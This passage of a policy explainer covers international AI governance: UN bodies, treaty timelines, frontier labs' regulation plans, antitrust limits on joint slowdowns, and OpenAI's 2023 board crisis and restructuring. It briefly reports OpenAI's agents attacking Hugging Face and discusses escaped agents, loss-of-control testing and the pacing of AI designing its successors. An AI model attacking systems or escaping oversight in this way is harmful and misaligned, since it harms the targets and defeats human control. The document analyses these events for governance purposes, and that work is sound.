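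### The UN bodies and China's organisation

The UN has created two AI bodies, but neither can make rules for labs or order them to hand over evidence. A UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024, and the UN committed to both at a summit that month, according to CSIS. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, as other UN bodies do for climate change and atomic radiation. In September 2026 it published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments meet to discuss policy.

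A scientific panel can still help governments reach a treaty. The UN set up its climate panel in 1988, and governments signed a climate convention four years later. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, and negotiators took another five years to agree on them for rich countries.

China has moved from proposing an AI organisation to founding one. Fu told the Security Council in September that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and invited more countries to join what he described as an open platform. That does not sound like a regulator with power over labs, though states that join would presumably accept any duties in its charter.

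| Initiative | Participants | Would it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 countries and the European Commission | No |
| Security Council meeting of 23 September | The Council's 15 members | No, but a later resolution could bind every UN member |
| American-Chinese incident channel | The United States and China | Probably only politically |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | No |
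| Manchester Compact | None yet | Not as a G20 declaration; a later treaty could |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Independent experts; UN member states | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join | Perhaps its members, but not labs directly |

### What states without frontier labs want

In September 2026 speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN's account of the speeches lists control, accountability and equitable access as prominent concerns. Most countries have no frontier lab to protect, so stricter rules would do them little direct harm, though they could lose a good deal if the rules slowed the spread of useful AI.

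The Call reflects this worry. Its signatories want trained evaluators in every region and oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. China makes a broader appeal to the same governments. In 2025 its vice foreign minister demanded equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits for all countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Fu has said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

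Rich countries can also lose access to AI models. In June 2026, Dutch and other European users abruptly lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed this to parliament and added that all users had lost access, not only Europeans. European governments had no say in the decision and no right to appeal it.

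A treaty that restrained only the labs would solve half of the problem for a country in this position. The country might also want the United States to promise not to withdraw a model without warning, at least from hospitals and other essential services that depend on it. The United States would be reluctant to promise this, because it might one day need to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. An agreement could allow emergency withdrawals and require the US government to explain each one afterwards.

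### Where the governments disagree

American, Chinese and Russian diplomats all defend national sovereignty, though for different reasons. Jurisdictional certification would address some of their objections by leaving enforcement to national regulators. But foreign auditors would still judge those regulators, and the American government would have to accept that its own regulators might fail the audit.

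Governments disagree over the forum partly because of voting rules. The United States can veto a Security Council resolution but has only one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority. China's preference for the UN as the main channel is consistent with that. The forum would also affect what the standards contain. A General Assembly text would probably promise more technology to poorer countries, while a small group of rich democracies could write detailed testing standards but would have trouble getting China to adopt them.

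Governments disagree most sharply over chips, because the proposals with the strongest enforcement depend on withholding them. Both Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the certification scheme could cut off the chip supply of a state that failed to regulate its labs. China would see this as closely resembling the American export controls it already faces and the technological barriers that Fu condemned. In mid-2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an alliance on AI and chips, at a ceremony in Washington. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) presented membership as a way to improve economic security.

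Pax Silica also shows that the United States will make international agreements about AI when they serve its industrial interests. China is likely to accept a chip penalty only if China helps write the rules and the penalty also applies to American violations. The mutual vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty would let China help write the rules but would make it harder to penalize American violations.

Governments have more room to bargain over access. States without labs could adopt common testing standards and close their markets to labs that failed the tests. In return, they would get dependable access to models that passed, and help with computing power and training for evaluators. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI bargain is difficult to complete because a few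 countries and their companies would have to supply most of the benefits.

### How long a treaty takes

Governments recently tried to combine safety and access in a pandemic treaty. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate it in December 2021, while Covid-19 was still spreading, and adopted it in May 2025, almost three and a half years later. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had left the talks in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO.

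Negotiators gave up or postponed several of the most disputed provisions. An early draft would have committed states to support temporary waivers of intellectual property rights, so that more factories could make vaccines. The final text instead relies on companies to share technology on terms they have agreed to. It contains no penalty for states that break it, and it explicitly denies the WHO's secretariat any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

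The central bargain also remained unfinished. Under it, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and in return get some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from them. The agreement sets a target of 20% of production from participating manufacturers but leaves the terms to an annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt the annex, which they had asked negotiators to finish by May 2026. The agreement then takes effect only after 60 states ratify it.

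If governments began negotiating an AI treaty in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, they would adopt it in mid-2030 and could not sign it until mid-2031. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, by the time the treaty was adopted, a compute limit chosen on the first day of talks would allow models about as capable as those that need 45 times as much compute today. That is another reason to put technical limits in annexes like ICAO's.

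A narrower treaty can take effect much faster. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, it took only until late October for a convention to come into force requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might have effects across borders. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in September. Agreement was easier because nobody had to give up a reactor or share a profitable technology. A similar AI convention could require governments to warn one another about escaped agents, as long as domestic laws made the labs report them promptly.

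## Why are the labs asking to be regulated, and should that count?

The companies that a treaty would restrain have themselves asked for rules. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models. Some observers think the labs are stuck in a race and need a government to slow them all down together. Others think the largest companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

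### The summer plans

On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plan for advanced AI in *Built for broad benefit*. According to The Decoder, they wanted an international body that could slow AI development. Altman later proposed an American-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency in the *Financial Times*. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to markets and frontier models to secure compliance. This is close to the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues designed, except that access to the labs' own products would be part of the reward.

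In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. Models above a compute threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or private testers under government supervision could run the tests. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of one of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei also wanted democracies to coordinate their rules, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

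In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Industry pays for FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman and Elon Musk praised it.

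The plans would lead to different results if a test showed that a new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Amodei's government agency could stop the launch. Hassabis's body could warn the lab, but in the voluntary phase the lab could launch anyway. Altman's forum could threaten to withdraw the lab's certificate, which would matter only if enough countries had joined.

### From the Security Council to a speed limit

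Altman told the Security Council in September that the most important decisions about AI could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reports that he also wanted systems to check whether states kept their commitments. Neither man asked the Council for a power to block models.

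Amodei had called for a slowdown eleven days earlier. By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had turned this call into five principles for an American law. Under these, the government could block training and internal use as well as public release, which no existing American statute allows. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from designing their own successors faster than people can follow.

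Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks, and that the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even the 60-to-90-day wait would gain only about two months. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Amodei supports talks with China, but most of his plan is domestic.

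On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity over N pieces is:

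perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece that actually came next, and so on. If the model gives the right piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. A better model scores lower, so a limit would be a score that labs promise not to go below until they can monitor such models reliably.

Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's equivalent figures on 4 December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores the reinforcement learning that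 follows pretraining. Kaplan also argued that labs could game the measure and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. On that estimate, two years under a perplexity limit would bring at least a year's worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed models, or for labs forced by a limit to focus on later stages of training.

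| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a model | American or international | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, summer | Left open; a new forum would certify labs and countries | Members could restrict access to their markets | International, led by the United States | Joining the forum |
| Amodei, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | The US government | American, coordinated with other democracies | Little, for models above the threshold |
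| Hassabis, July | A standards body that industry pays for | Nobody at first; market-access rules might follow | American-led, with international reach | Sharing models before release, at first |
| Altman and Amodei, Security Council | Left open | Nobody | International | Everything until states agree |
| Amodei, November | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the labs | The US government, even before release | American, alongside talks with China | Anthropic's own early steps |
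| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Left open | Nobody named | An agreement among labs | Everything |

The last proposal deals with the most powerful systems and has the least detail about how it would work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

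### The employees and the dissenters

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement doesn't ask any lab to slow down yet, so signing it required no immediate sacrifice from the companies. Still, it is hard to dismiss as one firm's strategy, because staff at four rivals agreed to it. One signatory added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

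Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest danger was an unequal distribution of powerful AI between a few companies and everyone else. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and called for more open-source tools. But he also wanted it to be mandatory to share full records of what an agent did in an incident. Hugging Face distributes open models and would lose from rules that favoured closed ones, though it was also the victim of the July attack.

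Meta signed neither the EU's code of practice nor the Paris Declaration, and it has said less than its chief scientist. Google did not sign the declaration either, although Hassabis has called for common standards. None of the plans in the table came from a Chinese lab, which will make it harder to present any of them to Beijing as a neutral starting point.

### Referee or gatekeeper

One reason to believe the labs is that they face the same incentives that make states afraid to regulate alone. A lab that waits three months while its rivals carry on may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Experts told Nolan that labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that applies the same rules to every company and includes checks that any slowdown is real.

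In economics, the opposing view dates back at least to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Axios reported in December that the Trump adviser David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) found a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied equally to every lab would preserve its lead.

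A sincere lab can still profit from the rule it wants. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support on principle and bootleggers support because it removes their competition. It is therefore more useful to look at what the companies do than to argue about whether their chief executives are sincere. Labs that want oversight would accept a government's power to stop them and support bills that create it. We would expect labs trying to shut out rivals to favour costs that small developers can't bear, restrictions on open-weight models, and influence over the testers.

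### Why the labs cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law supports the referee explanation, because it is part of the reason the labs don't settle the matter among themselves. The Sherman Act, an American law passed in 1890, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. A company that breaks the law can be fined $100 million, its executives can go to prison, and its customers can sue for three times their losses.

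Suppose five labs agree to delay their next models by three months. Without the delay, competition would have cut the price of a subscription from $20 a month to $18. If 40 million people subscribe, together they overpay by $240 million, and a court could award triple that, $720 million. The labs would say that the delay made everyone safer, but American courts are wary of that defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids led to dangerous buildings. The justices held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

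On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) had described several of those leaders supporting Amodei's essay. The subscribers will need more evidence than these public statements, because rivals can say the same thing without having agreed to do so. Each lab is also free to slow down on its own. Pachocki's version of the perplexity proposal, in which labs would individually adopt common limits, therefore seems legally safer than Altman and Brockman's call for labs to agree on them.

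A government rule avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with anyone. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, even if they hope it will hurt a competitor. The labs may therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that they could not lawfully agree on in private. This helps explain why they appeal to government, but the law protects a lab that wants an advantage just as well as one that wants impartial enforcement.

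Hassabis's plan could run into antitrust problems in its voluntary phase. FINRA operates under a federal statute, and a government agency approves its rules. An AI body without that backing would be a group of competitors, and a slowdown it coordinated could lead to another lawsuit. The White House Joint Commitment, under which rival labs agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, doesn't change the law. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

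An American waiver would also leave the labs open to legal action abroad, since the European Commission enforces its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. If states instead agreed on a limit and each wrote it into national law, the labs would be obeying governments and wouldn't need a pact with their rivals.

### Small developers and open-weight models

The plans largely spare small developers, which is not what the capture explanation predicts. Suppose tests and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab earning $20 billion and 20% for a company earning $100 million, so a rule that covered both would help the larger one. But Amodei's mandatory tests apply only above a compute threshold, and Axios found that all three summer plans were aimed at a small class of frontier models. A new company trying to reach the frontier would still pay the full $20 million,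 but it would already be spending hundreds of millions on development, so the added expense would probably not stop it. Long delays, or licences that depended on a good past record, would be a more serious barrier.

The evidence on open-weight models is harder to interpret, because concern for safety and commercial interest could each explain Amodei's positions. His June plan has no separate rule for these models, but it would let regulators reverse a dangerous release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. A regulator applying the plan would probably have to be stricter with open models from the start. There is a good safety reason for this, but it would also suit Anthropic, because free models compete with the ones it sells. The same is true of Amodei's support for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese labs that publish their weights.

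### What the labs did about particular bills

The lobbying record is more revealing. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Amodei has written of mixed feelings about the bill, but says Anthropic helped pass the later transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

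In April, Fortune (2026) described lobbying led by OpenAI executives through Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies the industry likes. Brockman was its biggest donor, and its first target for defeat was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. This is difficult to reconcile with the November essay, in which Brockman asked every frontier lab to accept limits. OpenAI reasonably prefers national and international rules to a patchwork of state laws, but only the state laws exist so far, with no international body to restrain the company.

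Anthropic's reputation suffered in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. It would have let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results, and it would have overridden some state laws.

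The word "imminent" could have made the power nearly useless. If a model gave a beginner good instructions for growing a virus, but nobody knew of anyone planning to use them, the lab could argue that no attack was imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and feared that passing the draft would prevent stronger regulation later.

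Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and left out some it would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it would accept. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the text. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect labs from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on these points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

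This record fits neither explanation well. A company trying to shut out small rivals would want strict rules that applied to as many developers as possible, but Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's political spending would have kept the rules on the largest labs light. The simplest explanation is that the labs do want common rules, but not ones that would seriously restrict them. In the five weeks when the three summer plans appeared, Washington twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, so some regulation was likely whatever the labs said, and helping to write it was the sensible commercial choice.

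### How much weight the requests deserve

A public call for regulation is weak evidence of a lab's motive, because a lab would make one whether it wanted a referee or an advantage. A commitment that requires a large sacrifice is better evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and a lab then campaigns for a bill that would let the government halt its own training runs. If a lab that wants a referee is three times as likely to do this as one that wants an advantage, the observer should now put the chance that the lab wants a referee at 75%. Anthropic's waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the waiting period to cost much.

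The labs' statements about danger deserve more weight than the remedies they propose. Their staff see unreleased models and know how often safeguards fail, while outsiders learn about many failures months later. But the warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, which is a reason to check the labs' claims against incident records and independent tests.

Governments can use a good proposal without trusting the people who made it. When the labs' leaders asked the G7 for a common standards body in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the offer self-serving but recommended accepting it, with binding enforcement and seats for governments and civil society. (Google and Meta are donors to Brookings.) Governments could improve the other plans in the same way. They could charge labs a fee and choose the evaluators themselves, so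 that no evaluator depended on a lab for its next contract. They could also start with the power to block a model, as Amodei proposed in June, and drop the "imminent risk" test from Anthropic's draft.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks this could end the deadlock over AI legislation, although the White House may still resist. If a bill gives the government power over training and internal use, the labs' lobbyists will have to support it, oppose it or try to weaken it.

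## What have OpenAI's leadership choices shown about self-governance?

Until a government has that power, what happens inside a frontier lab depends mostly on how the lab governs itself. OpenAI tried one of the most ambitious forms of self-governance, in which a charity's board could dismiss the chief executive of a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within five days.

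### A charity in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. By 2019 it needed more money for chips than donors would give, so it created a company whose investors could earn a capped return. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

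The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for a book on OpenAI, more than 90 of them current or former staff. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, reports that when Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, some of his team believed Microsoft had obtained more access to the technology than Sam Altman had told them. They feared that OpenAI could not stop Microsoft from using an unsafe model.

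Rumours about competitors also affected what OpenAI released. In 2020 safety staff largely stopped resisting the launch of GPT-3 after hearing that Google might soon release a similar model, but Google did not release one at the time. Amodei and several colleagues left that year to found Anthropic. In 2022 OpenAI's managers heard that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and the company put ChatGPT together in about two weeks. According to Hao, Anthropic had no plans for an early launch. The nonprofit had full legal control throughout, but that did not protect the company from competitive pressure.

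### The dismissal of November 2023

By late 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders who owned no shares in it. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

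More specific allegations came out later. In Hao's account, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. Altman also objected to a paper Toner had co-written, which compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. He allegedly told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever asked that director, who denied it. In testimony for a later lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said no single piece of evidence was decisive.

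These complaints mattered to the directors because they had few ways of learning what was happening in the company beyond Altman's reports and their own contacts. A board in that position cannot check a safety decision if it doubts what the chief executive tells it, even if no particular product is dangerous.

The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she soon pushed for Altman's return. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati signed first, according to the Chinese magazine, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed too.

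Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they controlled only the company, whose value depended on staff who could leave and computing power that Microsoft supplied. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same researchers would have built similar models under a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would have kept the name and offices, but its board would have had very little left to govern.

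Suppose the directors thought a new chief executive would improve matters by 10 points if the staff stayed, but that a mass departure would make them 90 points worse. If q is the probability of a mass departure, dismissal is worthwhile only when:

10 × (1 − q) > 90 × q

This holds when q is below 10%. The directors evidently thought the risk was low, because they believed Murati already ran much of the company's daily work. To find out how low it was, they would have needed to consult staff and investors, and what they learned might have stopped the dismissal. But they feared Altman would block the plan if he found out, so they kept it secret.

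Employees' financial interests strengthened their threat to leave. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. An employee with $2 million in shares had a strong reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his candour. Investors had a similar reason, and Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted the largest of them. Money may not have been everyone's reason for signing, since many employees trusted Altman and had heard no explanation for his removal. But a board that must keep its highly paid staff has less freedom to act than its charter suggests.

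### The case against the old board

OpenAI's new directors, Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and oversaw its review, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and given Altman back his seat.

The summary supported some criticisms of the old board. It found that the directors had not realised they would destabilise the company and had not let Altman address their concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). Taylor said the old board's concerns were not about product safety, security or the company's finances (OODA Loop,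 2024).

On this reading, OpenAI's self-governance failed briefly but corrected itself: four inexperienced directors nearly destroyed a successful company without explaining why, and everyone else repaired the damage. OpenAI then enlarged the board, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

The review only partly supports that story. It found that the old directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, and that trust between them and the company's two leaders had broken down. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if his conduct does not mandate it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, which made it awkward for them to judge whether he should have been dismissed.

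The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly. If they had published an explanation and chosen a successor who supported them, they might have kept more of the staff. But they would still have needed the consent of employees and Microsoft, neither of whom had a vote.

### What departing staff could say

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and a third group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web.

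Also in May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, but it corrected this abuse only after a journalist had exposed it.

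Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI trying to publish research on AI risks faced a "chilling effect". He said the loss of safety-minded directors in 2023 had added to his doubts about the company's culture. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, and people change jobs for many reasons, so the number of departures is weaker evidence than the contracts.

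### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares in place of control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have legal authority over charities and were examining the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

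The final version of OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. Microsoft received about 27% of the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received only about 26%, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The two attorneys general agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose the deal. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders would earn. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

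On paper, this arrangement is stronger than the one in 2023, because directors can now stop a launch without dismissing the chief executive. Staff are less likely to resign over a three-month delay than over the loss of a leader. But when the deal took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the foundation's board. The committee's explicit power to halt also covers releases, but the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. For a model like that, the committee would have to rely on its broader power to require safeguards.

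OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, then dropped the plan while two public officials with power over the deal were examining it. The final structure therefore owes a lot to people outside the company, though an optimist about self-governance can still count it as a success.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he alleged that the two men had taken this money for a charity and then used it to build a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had once wanted to control a for-profit version himself and was now trying to damage a rival. After a trial in spring 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The restructuring stood, but the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's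 leaders had broken a promise to its donors.

### Brockman's wider role

Brockman, OpenAI's president, gained much more authority in 2026. In April he took over the product organisation while Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, was on medical leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reported that he later officially took over product strategy. Simo left her post in July and remained an adviser.

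In August, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and its former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that they were leaving. Dresser wrote that she had "made the difficult decision" to go, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Greg Brockman had called her to say her time there was coming to an end. Both accounts could be true, since companies often let executives present someone else's decision as their own.

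The heads of ethics and of safety systems left around the same time, as did Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment before becoming chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted one source who called Brockman "a founder in founder mode". Another source described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Brockman publicly presented the departures as a change in the company's focus.

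The changes to safety work deserve more attention than the replacement of sales executives, which is ordinary management before a stock-market listing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended a plan to put safety work inside the research organisation, where specialists can influence a model while colleagues are still building it. A separate team may see the model too late to change much. Under Chen's plan, however, the specialists report to managers responsible for producing the model. If a safety test would delay a training run by a month, the same manager has to decide whether the test or the schedule matters more.

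Employees still had some influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute in which staff made Brockman retreat. In 2023 employees had used their influence to bring back a chief executive, so the same pressure can either restrain leaders or protect them. Employee pressure is an unreliable safeguard because it depends on what most of the staff want and how much they know.

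### The three dismissed safety researchers

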